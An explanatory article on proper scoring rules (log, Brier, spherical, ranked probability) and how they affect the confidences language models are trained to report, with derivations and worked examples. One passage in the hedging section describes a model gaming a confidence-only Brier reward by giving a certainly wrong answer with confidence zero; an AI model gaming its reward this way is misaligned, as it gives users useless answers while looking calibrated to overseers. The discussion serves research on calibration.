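# Log, Brier, spherical and ranked-probability losses: how the choice of scoring rule shapes the probabilities a trained model reports

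## Scoring rules and the probabilities a model reports

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probability forecast against what happened. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance, for example, the rule assigns a number based on that forecast and whether it rained. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could often get better scores by "playing the system" than by saying what they expected, and proposed a squared-error score, now called the Brier score, to remove that incentive. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. The spherical score came from psychology in the 1960s, and atmospheric scientists added scores for ordered outcomes, such as light, moderate and heavy rain, at the end of that decade.

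Machine learning uses the same functions to train models. A language model learns to predict the next word by minimising the logarithmic score, also called cross-entropy. More recently, researchers have used scoring rules to fine-tune language models to state how likely their answers are to be right. The log, Brier, spherical and ranked probability scores all have the property Brier wanted, which is that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. They differ in how they score any other reported probability.

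### Where to read a model's credence

A model's credence is the probability it gives to a claim or an outcome. Researchers read it from token probabilities, an output head, or a number that the model writes. These methods can give very different values even for the same answer.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D form a forecast over the four options. Longer answers are harder, because different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability of a single answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which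 have had only next-token training, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They got about 70 percent of questions right when they were 70 percent confident, for example. Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned at length before answering. The paper attributes the base models' calibration to the loss they were trained on. If a model is 70 percent confident on questions it gets right 60 percent of the time, moving some probability off its top answer would lower its cross-entropy, and training should make that change because it is easy to learn.

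A method that needs less computation scores an answer by averaging the probabilities of its tokens, but those probabilities depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and varied only that text, across five open models and four question sets. The mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set under the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 under the original prompt. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its earlier reasoning has usually determined that answer, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 1 whether or not it is right.

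A confidence score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows this with an output head, a small extra layer that maps a model's internal state to a probability. The head had 2,305 parameters and was fitted to a frozen model of two billion parameters, using labels for right and wrong answers. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for token probabilities and little better than chance for the model's written score. But the head was poorly calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.22, compared with 0.07 for the written score. Its Brier score, 0.16, was no better than someone could get by reporting the overall success rate for every answer. Nearly all the test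 questions came from a single reading-comprehension set, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models and tasks.

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out beside its answer. It works for commercial models whose internal states and token probabilities are hidden. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes prompts that ask for several guesses with a probability for each. Written numbers tend to be coarse. In the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch, the written score took only eight values over 10,705 answers. Some of the lost detail can be recovered, because the tokens that make up a written "95" have probabilities of their own. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes weighting each possible digit by its probability to get a continuous estimate.

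### Training by loss and training by reward

A scoring rule can train these credences in two ways. In supervised training, the reported probabilities are inside the network and the score is a smooth function of them, so the optimiser can differentiate the score and adjust the network's weights. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a single credence this way, reading it from the next-token distribution and using cross-entropy against the share of sampled answers that were correct. That share is a noisy estimate of the true success rate, but cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the noise averages out and the best report is still the true rate.

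The log score is more practical for whole texts because it needs only the probability of the text that occurred. The Brier and spherical scores also need a sum over every possible text, which no computer can carry out. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring one token at a time, so the sum is only over the vocabulary, whose probabilities the model already computes.

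In reinforcement learning, the model reports its probability as text, writing its reasoning, an answer and a number such as "0.7". A program checks the answer and returns the score as a reward, and training makes the whole response more or less likely in future. With the Brier score, the reward for reporting 0.7 is −0.09 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. The model learns from differences in reward between its sampled responses, not from a derivative of the score with respect to the reported number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model in this way with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The reward affects the answer as well as the reported probability, whereas a supervised loss on a fixed answer affects only the probability.

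Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, combined the two. Their model writes its confidence as a single token from 0 to 100. Instead of sampling one token and scoring it, they compute the Brier loss for every possible token and average these losses, weighted by the probability of each token. If the answer is right with probability $p$, and the model puts weight $w_c$ on writing the confidence $c$, the expected loss is

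$$p(1-p)+\sum_c w_c\,(c-p)^2 .$$

The model minimises its expected loss by putting all its probability on the number nearest to $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, a model that writes 60 half the time and 80 the other half has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always writes 70. The loss therefore pushes the spread of the model's probabilities over the confidence tokens towards zero, and the model expresses its doubt about the answer through the number it writes rather than through that spread. In experiments on the kind of question each model had trained on, the method cut the ECE of a Llama model from 0.48 to 0.04, but cut that of a Qwen model only from 0.63 to 0.42.

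### Expected loss, strict propriety and regret

Suppose there are $K$ possible outcomes with true probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$, and the model reports $q=(q_1,\dots,q_K)$. A scoring rule gives a loss $L(q,i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs. The expected loss is the average over what might happen:

$$L(q,p)=\sum_i p_i\,L(q,i).$$

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than $q=p$, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The extra expected loss from reporting $q$ instead of the truth, $L(q,p)-L(p,p)$, is the regret. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it the divergence, which is the statisticians' term. They also warn that the literature has two sign conventions. They write scores as losses, where lower is better, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write them as rewards in *Strictly Proper Scoring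 Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of the field's standard reference.

Once a model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the "true probability" that it is correct needs careful interpretation. Its correctness can still be uncertain given the model's limited information, and the probability the model can learn from training is how often similar answers to similar questions are right.

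Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a model reports a probability $q$. With two outcomes, the Brier score is often written as a single squared term, and its expected loss is $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$. This is 0.25 for a report of 0.5, 0.21 for 0.7 and 0.25 for 0.9. The expected log loss is $-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is 0.693, 0.611 and 0.765 for the same reports. Of the three reports, the true probability has the lowest expected loss under both rules. More generally, if the true probability is $p$, the expected Brier loss changes with $q$ at the rate $2(q-p)$ and the expected log loss at the rate $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. Both rates are negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above, so each expected loss has its only minimum at $q=p$.

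If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same regret under the Brier score, $(q-p)^2 = 0.04$. Under the log score, the regret is 0.082 for the report of 0.5 and 0.154 for the report of 0.9, nearly twice as much.

Brier used the same frequencies in his original paper, with rain on three days out of ten. He summed the squared error over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every figure. A forecaster who gave rain a 0.3 chance every day would score 0.42, and one who said 0.2 every day would score 0.44.

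Plausible rules can fail the test. Suppose the score is the probability given to whatever happened, and an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. A report of 0.7 would score $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ on average, a report of 0.9 would score 0.66, and a report of 1 would score 0.70. Under this linear rule, reporting 1 gives the highest average score for any event that is more likely than not.

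### The four scores

In the formulas below for more than two outcomes, $i$ is the outcome that occurred, and $y_j$ is 1 if $j = i$ and 0 otherwise.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$L_{\log}=-\ln q_i .$$

The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes:

$$L_{\text{Brier}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(q_j-y_j)^2 .$$

The spherical score divides the probability of what happened by the length of the whole probability vector. Authors usually leave it as a reward, so that higher is better, and put a minus sign in front to train on it:

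$$S_{\text{sph}}=\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}} .$$

The ranked probability score, or RPS, is for outcomes that have an order. It compares running totals, $Q_k=q_1+\dots+q_k$ for the report and $Y_k=y_1+\dots+y_k$ for the outcome:

$$L_{\text{RPS}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Q_k-Y_k)^2 .$$

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, an integral over all thresholds replaces the sum, giving the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

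The spherical score and the RPS are strictly proper too. The expected spherical score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the vectors of reported and true probabilities. It is largest when the vectors point in the same direction, which makes them equal because each sums to one. The RPS is a sum of Brier terms, one for each event "the outcome is $k$ or lower", and the best report for each term is the true cumulative probability.

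Three forecasts over five ordered outcomes show how the scoring rules differ. Each forecast gives probability 0.6 to the third outcome, which then occurs, but spreads the remaining 0.4 differently.

| Forecast | Log (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Spherical (higher is better) | RPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.511 | 0.20 | 0.949 | 0.10 |
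| B = (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.905 | 0.08 |
| C = (0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.905 | 0.16 |

The log score gives A, B and C the same score because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is essentially the only strictly proper score with this property. The Brier and spherical scores are non-local, and both rate A best because it spreads its misplaced probability evenly. They rate B and C equally because neither formula takes account of the order of the outcomes, so rearranging the four outcomes that did not occur leaves both scores unchanged.

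Only the RPS separates B from C, because it is distance-sensitive: its loss is smaller when misplaced probability lies near the outcome that occurred. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) defines this exactly, using running totals of the forecast probabilities. One forecast is more distant than another if its running total is at least as high everywhere below the outcome and no higher from the outcome upwards, and the two forecasts are not identical. A distance-sensitive score must give the more distant forecast the worse score. The running totals are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 1 for C, and 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1 for B, so C is more distant than B. Forecast A lies between them, and the RPS ranks B best, then A, then C.

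Non-local scores are often called distance-sensitive, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation of the forecasting package scoringrules. It is better to keep the terms apart, because the Brier score is non-local but not sensitive to distance, as the tie between B and C shows. A score can be sensitive to distance and still reward honest forecasts. *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation*, a 2009 paper by Jose, Nau and Winkler, constructs families of distance-sensitive scores that are strictly proper.

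### Hedging and strategic misreporting

People sometimes suspect that forecasters have an incentive to misstate their probabilities when a score depends on the whole reported distribution or gives credit for near misses.

Hedging means reporting a distribution other than one's own belief in order to guard against a bad score. Typically, the forecaster reports a less extreme probability, such as 0.7 instead of 0.9. Under a proper scoring rule, this cannot reduce the average loss the forecaster expects, but it can reduce the worst-case loss. If the event fails to happen, the log loss is 2.30 for a report of 0.9 and 1.20 for a report of 0.7. According to the Alignment Forum page on scoring rules, forecasters under the log score may be drawn towards caution for this reason. Hedging can also make a report sharper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an improper score that subtracts both the squared error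 of the forecast's mean and the forecast's variance. The best strategy under it is to name a single value with complete certainty, which they also call hedging.

A flat reported distribution is also weak evidence of hedging. A model that has learned little about a question should spread its probability widely, and an undertrained model may do so without hedging.

Strategic misreporting is a broader term that covers any report or answer that departs from the model's best estimate because the departure earns more reward. The stated probability need not be false. Suppose a model chooses its own answer and the only reward is the negative Brier score of its confidence. If its best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, an honest report of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average. If the model instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible score,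 because its confidence is accurate even though the answer is useless. Damani and colleagues raise this concern and add a reward for correct answers to address it.

A model that knew the true probabilities for a fixed question, and whose only reward was its expected score, would report those probabilities under any of the four scores. Real models are imperfect forecasters, however, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

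## The log score and locality

With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth, local and strictly proper score, up to a scale factor and an added term that the forecaster cannot affect. Statisticians usually credit this theorem to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). Waghmare and Ziegel also cite Shuford and colleagues, who derived the log score from a set of axioms in 1966.

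### Why an honest local score must be a logarithm

Suppose a local rule gives a loss of $s(q_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs, where $s$ is a smooth function. A forecaster who is reporting the true probabilities now moves a tiny amount of probability, $\varepsilon$, from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected loss changes by about

$$\varepsilon\,[\,p_1 s'(p_1)-p_2 s'(p_2)\,].$$

The bracket must be zero, because otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would lower the expected loss, and the true probabilities would not be the best report. So $p_1 s'(p_1)$ must equal $p_2 s'(p_2)$. For example, if the two outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the loss must be twice as steep at 0.3 as at 0.6, because the second outcome happens half as often.

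This has to hold whatever the true probabilities are. When there are at least three outcomes, the others can take up any probability that outcomes 1 and 2 leave over, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ can vary independently as long as they add up to less than 1. If $p_1$ stays at 0.1, then $p_2$ can take any value between 0 and 0.9, and $p_2 s'(p_2)$ must have the same value throughout. A smaller $p_1$ extends this range as close to 1 as one likes. The product $q\,s'(q)$ is therefore a constant, which we can write as $-\lambda$:

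$$q\,s'(q)=-\lambda,\qquad s'(q)=-\frac{\lambda}{q},\qquad s(q)=-\lambda\ln q+c .$$

For the rule to be strictly proper, $\lambda$ must be positive. $c$ does not affect which report is best, and it can differ from one outcome to another. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012) state the theorem in this more general form in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*. They derive the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1.

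Other local rules give forecasters a reason to misreport. For example, the loss $(1-q_i)^2$ counts only the squared error for the outcome that occurred. If three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.324. The best report is 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which calls the least likely outcome impossible and has an expected loss of 0.300. The full Brier score removes this incentive by adding the squares of the probabilities reported for the outcomes that did not occur.

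### The exception for two outcomes

With only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 must give no rain 0.3. Every score for a yes-or-no event is therefore local, because the probability given to the actual outcome determines the whole forecast.

The derivation above also stops working. There is no third outcome to take up the slack, so $p_2$ can only be $1-p_1$, and the condition for honesty becomes

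$$p\,s'(p)=(1-p)\,s'(1-p).$$

This requires $q\,s'(q)$ to have the same value at any probability and its complement, such as 0.3 and 0.7, but it does not have to be constant. For the log score, $q\,s'(q)$ is always −1. For the Brier score, written as the single term $(1-q)^2$, it is $-2q(1-q)$, and replacing $q$ with $1-q$ does not change it. The spherical score also satisfies the condition.

*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) overlooks this exception in its proof that the log score is unique. The proof starts with two outcomes, derives the condition above and concludes that $s'(q)$ must be proportional to $1/q$. That step is wrong, since the Brier score meets the same condition. The result still holds because the proof also assumes a rule for how scores combine when a forecaster first predicts a group of outcomes and then one outcome within the group. If the score is continuous, this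 second assumption is enough to make it logarithmic.

### What binary experiments compare

Many experiments train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Locality cannot explain any difference in results between the log, Brier and spherical scores in these experiments, because there are only two outcomes, right and wrong. The scores differ in how steeply the loss changes at each probability and in whether the loss has an upper limit.

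A result by Schervish (1989), which Gneiting and Raftery present, lets us compare how steep these scores are. Some actions are worth taking only if an event's probability is above a threshold. One person might carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10 percent, while another waits until it is 90 percent. Under mild conditions, any proper score for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted total of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The scores differ only in their weights. The Brier score gives every threshold $t$ the same weight, and the log score gives it a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$. The same calculation for the spherical score gives $(t^2+(1-t)^2)^{-3/2}$. The table shows these weights relative to the weight at 0.5.

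| Threshold | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 1 | 0.36 |

The weights are symmetric, so they are the same at 0.1 as at 0.9, and the same at 0.01 as at 0.99. The log score gives most weight to decisions that depend on whether something is nearly certain, while the spherical score gives most weight to decisions near even odds. If a model can't fit every case, the choice of score therefore affects which errors training reduces most. The single-term Brier loss cannot exceed 1 and the spherical reward stays between 0 and 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the outcome had a reported probability of 0.01, and 9.2 when it had 0.0001.

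An experiment on locality needs at least three outcomes, so that two forecasts can give the same probability to the outcome that occurred and divide the rest differently. Even then, the log and Brier scores differ in both locality and steepness. One could separate these effects by comparing the log score with a sum of binary log scores, one for each event "the outcome is $j$". This sum is strictly proper and unbounded. With two outcomes it is twice the log score, but with three or more it also depends on the probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur.

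### Why locality suits language models

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$-\ln q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

For example, if a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log loss is 2.41. The losses for the three tokens are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. Minimising the log loss of each next token therefore minimises the log loss of the whole text. The total also does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. A word with probability 0.1 has the same loss whether it is a single token or two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5.

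Other scores can also be applied token by token. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) show in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* that adding proper scores for parts of an outcome, including parts conditional on other parts, gives a proper score for the whole. But adding the Brier scores of the tokens gives a different rule from the Brier score of the whole text, which includes a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that sum would have about $10^{94}$ terms for texts of 20 tokens. The log score is the same whether it is computed token by token or on the whole text, and neither computation needs this sum.

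Although the log score depends only on the token that occurred, training with it changes the probabilities of the others. The network computes a number $z_j$ for every token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. In terms of these numbers, the loss when token $i$ occurs is

$$-z_i+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The second term includes the whole vocabulary. A training step raises the number for the token that occurred and lowers every other token's number in proportion to that token's current probability. Over many examples, the log score therefore gives the model information about the alternatives too. If similar passages continue with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, giving each a probability of 0.5 minimizes the average loss.

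### The case for counting only what happened

Bernardo considered a scientist who reports conclusions as a probability distribution. He argued that we should judge these conclusions only by the probability the scientist gave to a small interval around the true value. If the scientist's reward must also be proper, it has to be logarithmic. The expected benefit of an experiment is then the expected reduction in the scientist's uncertainty, as measured by Shannon's information theory. This matters because scientists often cannot say in advance what their results will be worth. A blog post about the paper, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, describes locality as reasonable but harder to motivate than honesty.

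Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a more detailed case for locality by showing what can go wrong without it. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the first one occurs. One forecast gave it a probability of 0.4 and put the other 0.6 on the second outcome. A rival forecast gave the first outcome 0.3 and each of the other seven 0.1. The log score favours the first forecast, with a loss of 0.92 compared with 1.20. The Brier score favours the rival, with a loss of 0.56 compared with 0.72, and so does the spherical score. Du calls a score "implausible" if such reversals have no limit, so that a forecast can give the actual outcome a thousand times its rival's probability and still score worse. The Brier, spherical and continuous ranked probability scores are implausible in this sense.

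Du also argues that the log score is easier to interpret. With logarithms to base 2, a one-bit advantage means that a forecast typically gave the outcome twice as much probability as its rival did. In gambling, the log score determines how fast a gambler's money grows if they split all of it among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities.

Another advantage of the log score for continuous quantities is that changing the scale of measurement does not alter its comparisons. The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a forecast of speed is also a forecast of power. Converting from speed to power multiplies both rival densities at the observed value by the same factor, so the difference between their log scores stays the same. The non-local scores Du considers can favour one forecast for speed and the other for power, even though each forecast contains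 the same information in either form. This argument does not apply to a fixed list of categories, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, because renaming them leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Du accepts that locality alone does not settle which score is better. One of Du's examples also shows that locality does not fully determine which forecast a score favours. The outcomes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasts have the right mean, but one is too wide by some factor and the other is too narrow by the same factor. The log and quadratic scores favour the wide forecast, the continuous ranked probability score favours the narrow one, and the spherical score rates them equally.

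### Objections to locality

Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's argument "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that give credit for near misses. In *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, Ehm and Gneiting (2012) write that locality and sensitivity to distance seem mutually exclusive and that it is unclear which is more compelling.

The quality of a decision based on a forecast usually depends on more than one of the forecast's probabilities. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, show how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper score. The user takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and the score is the resulting loss. Suppose a town can put up a flood barrier for 10 units, and heavy rain without the barrier would cause 100 units of damage. The town should put up the barrier if the chance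 of heavy rain is above 10 percent. Two forecasts both give light rain a probability of 0.6, but one gives heavy rain 0.05 and the other gives it 0.2. If the rain is light, the town loses nothing with the first forecast and 10 units with the second, but a local score would be the same for both because each gave light rain the same probability.

This is a strong reply to the claim that only the probability of the actual outcome should ever matter. Similarly, in examples like Du's, someone who relied on the forecast that put 0.6 on a wrong outcome might have prepared only for that outcome. But the reply does not show that the log score is a bad choice, because the log score also corresponds to a decision problem, the gambler's. When nobody knows how people will use a forecast, neither the gambler's problem nor the town's is an obvious default.

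The game theorist Reinhard Selten raised a different objection, that the log score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Shao and colleagues cite this criticism in their work on training language models with other scores. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a thousand. Under the log score, the regret is about 0.006 for a report of one in a million, and infinite for a report of zero. Under the single-term Brier score, it is about one millionth for either report.

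Whether an infinite loss is reasonable depends on the use. A bookmaker who offers unlimited odds against a one-in-a-thousand event will eventually go bankrupt, but for most purposes the difference between 0.001 and 0 is negligible. In training, a single garbled or mislabelled example can produce a very large loss. Setting a minimum probability would prevent this, but it would also change the scoring rule. With three or more outcomes, no smooth and strictly proper score can be both local and bounded, because the theorem requires such a local score to be logarithmic, and a logarithm has no lower limit as the probability approaches 0.

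Ehm and Gneiting compared two methods of correcting temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, using 23,691 cases. The same method came out slightly ahead on the log score, two scores that are local in a weaker sense, the quadratic score and the spherical score. The two methods had similar scores, however, so this was not a demanding test. The uncorrected forecasts did worse on every score, but the gap was far larger on the log score. Their average log loss was 21.4, compared with about 2.5 after correction, while their average spherical reward was 0.217, compared with about 0.32.

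For continuous quantities, the log score can also be arbitrarily good, because a density has no upper limit. If a thermometer records only whole degrees, a forecaster can put very narrow spikes at the whole numbers and get an excellent score without knowing more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. It disappears if the score uses cumulative probabilities, or if the forecaster has to assign probabilities to the possible readings instead of giving a density.

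### Weaker forms of locality

The theorem assumes that a local score uses only the probability, or the density, at the outcome itself. Other proper scores become possible if a score can also use the forecast very close to the outcome. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which uses the slope and curvature of the log density at the observed value $x$:

$$L_{\text{Hyv}}=(\ln q)''(x)+\tfrac12\big[(\ln q)'(x)\big]^2 .$$

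For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Hyvärinen score is $(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^4)-1/\sigma^2$. Parry and colleagues describe a large family of local scores that, like this one, use derivatives of the forecast density. A score's order is the highest derivative it uses. Beyond the log score, such scores exist for every even order from 2 upwards but for no odd order.

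These new scores do not need the normalising constant, the number that makes a density integrate to 1. Multiplying a density by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm, and differentiation removes it. For many flexible models the normalising constant is too hard to compute, which rules out the log score. Such models can be trained by minimising the Hyvärinen score instead, a method called score matching, which Waghmare and Ziegel note underlies many recent advances in generative modelling.

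Because the Hyvärinen score ignores the normalizing constant, it cannot recover how a forecaster's probability is divided between regions separated by zero density. Ehm and Gneiting describe densities with two humps, one above zero and one below, which touch only at zero, where the density vanishes. The score is the same whether the forecast puts 90 percent of its probability on the positive hump or 10 percent, because changing the balance does not alter the slope or curvature of the log density within either hump. The score is strictly proper for densities that are smooth and positive everywhere.

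Discrete outcomes have no slopes, so Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry instead specify which outcomes count as neighbours. They call a score local if it depends only on the probabilities of the outcome that occurred and its neighbours. For counts, the neighbours could be the numbers one above and one below. The score can then use ratios of neighbouring probabilities, in which the normalising constant cancels.

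Some choices of neighbours allow proper scoring rules that ignore part of the forecast. For example, if there are three outcomes and only the first two are neighbours, the Brier score for the event "the third outcome occurs" qualifies. It is proper, but it treats the first two outcomes as one, so it does not depend on how a forecaster divides probability between them.

When the outcome is a list of several answers, such as yes or no to each of 20 questions, a more useful choice is to call two lists neighbours if they differ in a single answer. The score then grades the probability of each answer given all the others, which requires comparing only two lists at a time instead of summing over about a million. If every list has a positive probability, these conditional probabilities determine the whole distribution, so the total score is strictly proper when the score for each answer is. Using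 the log score for each answer gives the pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975, and using the Brier score gives a method called ratio matching.

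## The Brier and spherical scores: what the unobserved outcomes add

Expanding the squares in the Brier score separates the probability of the outcome that occurred, $q_i$, from the rest of the forecast:

$$L_{\text{Brier}}=1-2q_i+\sum_j q_j^2 .$$

The Brier score rewards the forecaster for $q_i$ and applies a penalty equal to the sum of the squared probabilities. This penalty is the same whichever outcome occurs. It is 1 for a forecast that puts everything on one outcome, and $1/K$ for an even spread over $K$ outcomes. It also equals the chance that two outcomes drawn at random from the forecast are the same, so the score can be estimated for models that can generate text but cannot give its probability, as *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) does. Two samples from the model are enough for an unbiased estimate, which comes from checking whether they match each other and whether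 they match the real text.

The spherical score divides $q_i$ by the forecast's length, which is the square root of the same sum. The result is the cosine of the angle between the forecast and a perfect forecast, which gives the actual outcome a probability of 1.

Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the correct one a probability $q_i$ of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the Brier loss is 0.48. If one wrong option gets the whole 0.6, the loss is 0.72. The spherical reward falls from 0.76 to 0.55, because the angle between the forecast and outcome vectors widens from 41 to 56 degrees. The log loss is 0.92 in both cases. For a given $q_i$, the Brier and spherical scores are best when the remaining probability is spread evenly, because numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal.

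### Why an even spread is not the best report

This gives the forecaster no reason to flatten a forecast, because the forecaster reports before knowing which outcome will occur, and moving probability away from a likely outcome worsens the score if that outcome happens.

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One forecaster reports these numbers, and another reports 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table shows their Brier losses.

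| Outcome that occurs | True probability | Honest report | Evened report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The evened report does better than the honest one if the first or third outcome occurs, which happens seven times in ten, but it does worse on average. The spherical score shows the same pattern, with average rewards of 0.678 for the honest report and 0.663 for the evened one. Evening out the report could therefore help someone who wants to beat a rival as often as possible, but not someone who wants the best average score.

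In general, moving a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome 2 to outcome 1 raises the expected credit by $2\varepsilon(p_1-p_2)$ and the charge by about $2\varepsilon(q_1-q_2)$. If the report equals the true probabilities, the two changes cancel to first order. If $q_1-q_2$ is smaller than $p_1-p_2$, the report gives outcome 1 too little probability relative to outcome 2, and the move improves the expected score.

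### The regret of each score

Averaging the Brier loss over the true probabilities gives

$$1-2\sum_j p_jq_j+\sum_j q_j^2=\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+\sum_j(q_j-p_j)^2 .$$

The first bracket is the loss that even a perfect forecaster expects, and the last sum is the regret. For the spherical score, the regret is the length of the true probability vector times one minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between truth and report. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory:

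$$R_{\text{Brier}}=\sum_j(q_j-p_j)^2,\qquad R_{\text{sph}}=\lVert p\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta),\qquad R_{\log}=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

In the example above, the evened report has a regret of 0.020 under the Brier score, 0.015 under the spherical score and 0.052 under the log score. The log score penalises it too because each outcome occurs some of the time.

Brier regret stays the same when the true and reported distributions are swapped. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with this symmetry. With 100 outcomes, reporting equal probabilities when one outcome is certain gives a Brier regret of 0.99, and so does reporting certainty in one outcome when all 100 are equally likely. In the same two cases, the spherical regrets are 0.90 and 0.09, and the log regrets are 4.6 and infinity.

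### Gradients through a softmax

The numbers $z_j$ that a network turns into probabilities are its logits, and the function that turns them is the softmax. Raising the correct option's logit $z_i$ changes the probabilities at the rates

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial z_i}=q_i(1-q_i),\qquad \frac{\partial q_j}{\partial z_i}=-q_iq_j\quad (j\neq i).$$

The first rate is close to zero when $q_i$ is close to zero. When a network assigns almost no probability to the correct option, the softmax is nearly flat, so changing the logit has little effect on the probability.

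The log score compensates exactly. Its slope with respect to $q_i$ is $-1/q_i$, and multiplying by $q_i(1-q_i)$ cancels the small factor. The upward push on the correct logit, which is minus the gradient of the loss, is

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\log}}{\partial z_i}=1-q_i .$$

The Brier score has no $1/q_i$ to cancel the small factor. The credit $2q_i$ contributes $2q_i(1-q_i)$ to the push, and the change in the charge takes away $2q_i(q_i-\sum_j q_j^2)$. Together they give

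$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{Brier}}}{\partial z_i}=2q_i\Big(1-2q_i+\sum_j q_j^2\Big)=2q_i\,L_{\text{Brier}} .$$

The push is therefore the loss multiplied by $2q_i$. With two options, it is $4q_i(1-q_i)^2$. If the correct option has a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.004, compared with 0.999 under the log score. Writing the binary Brier score as a single squared term would halve the Brier push.

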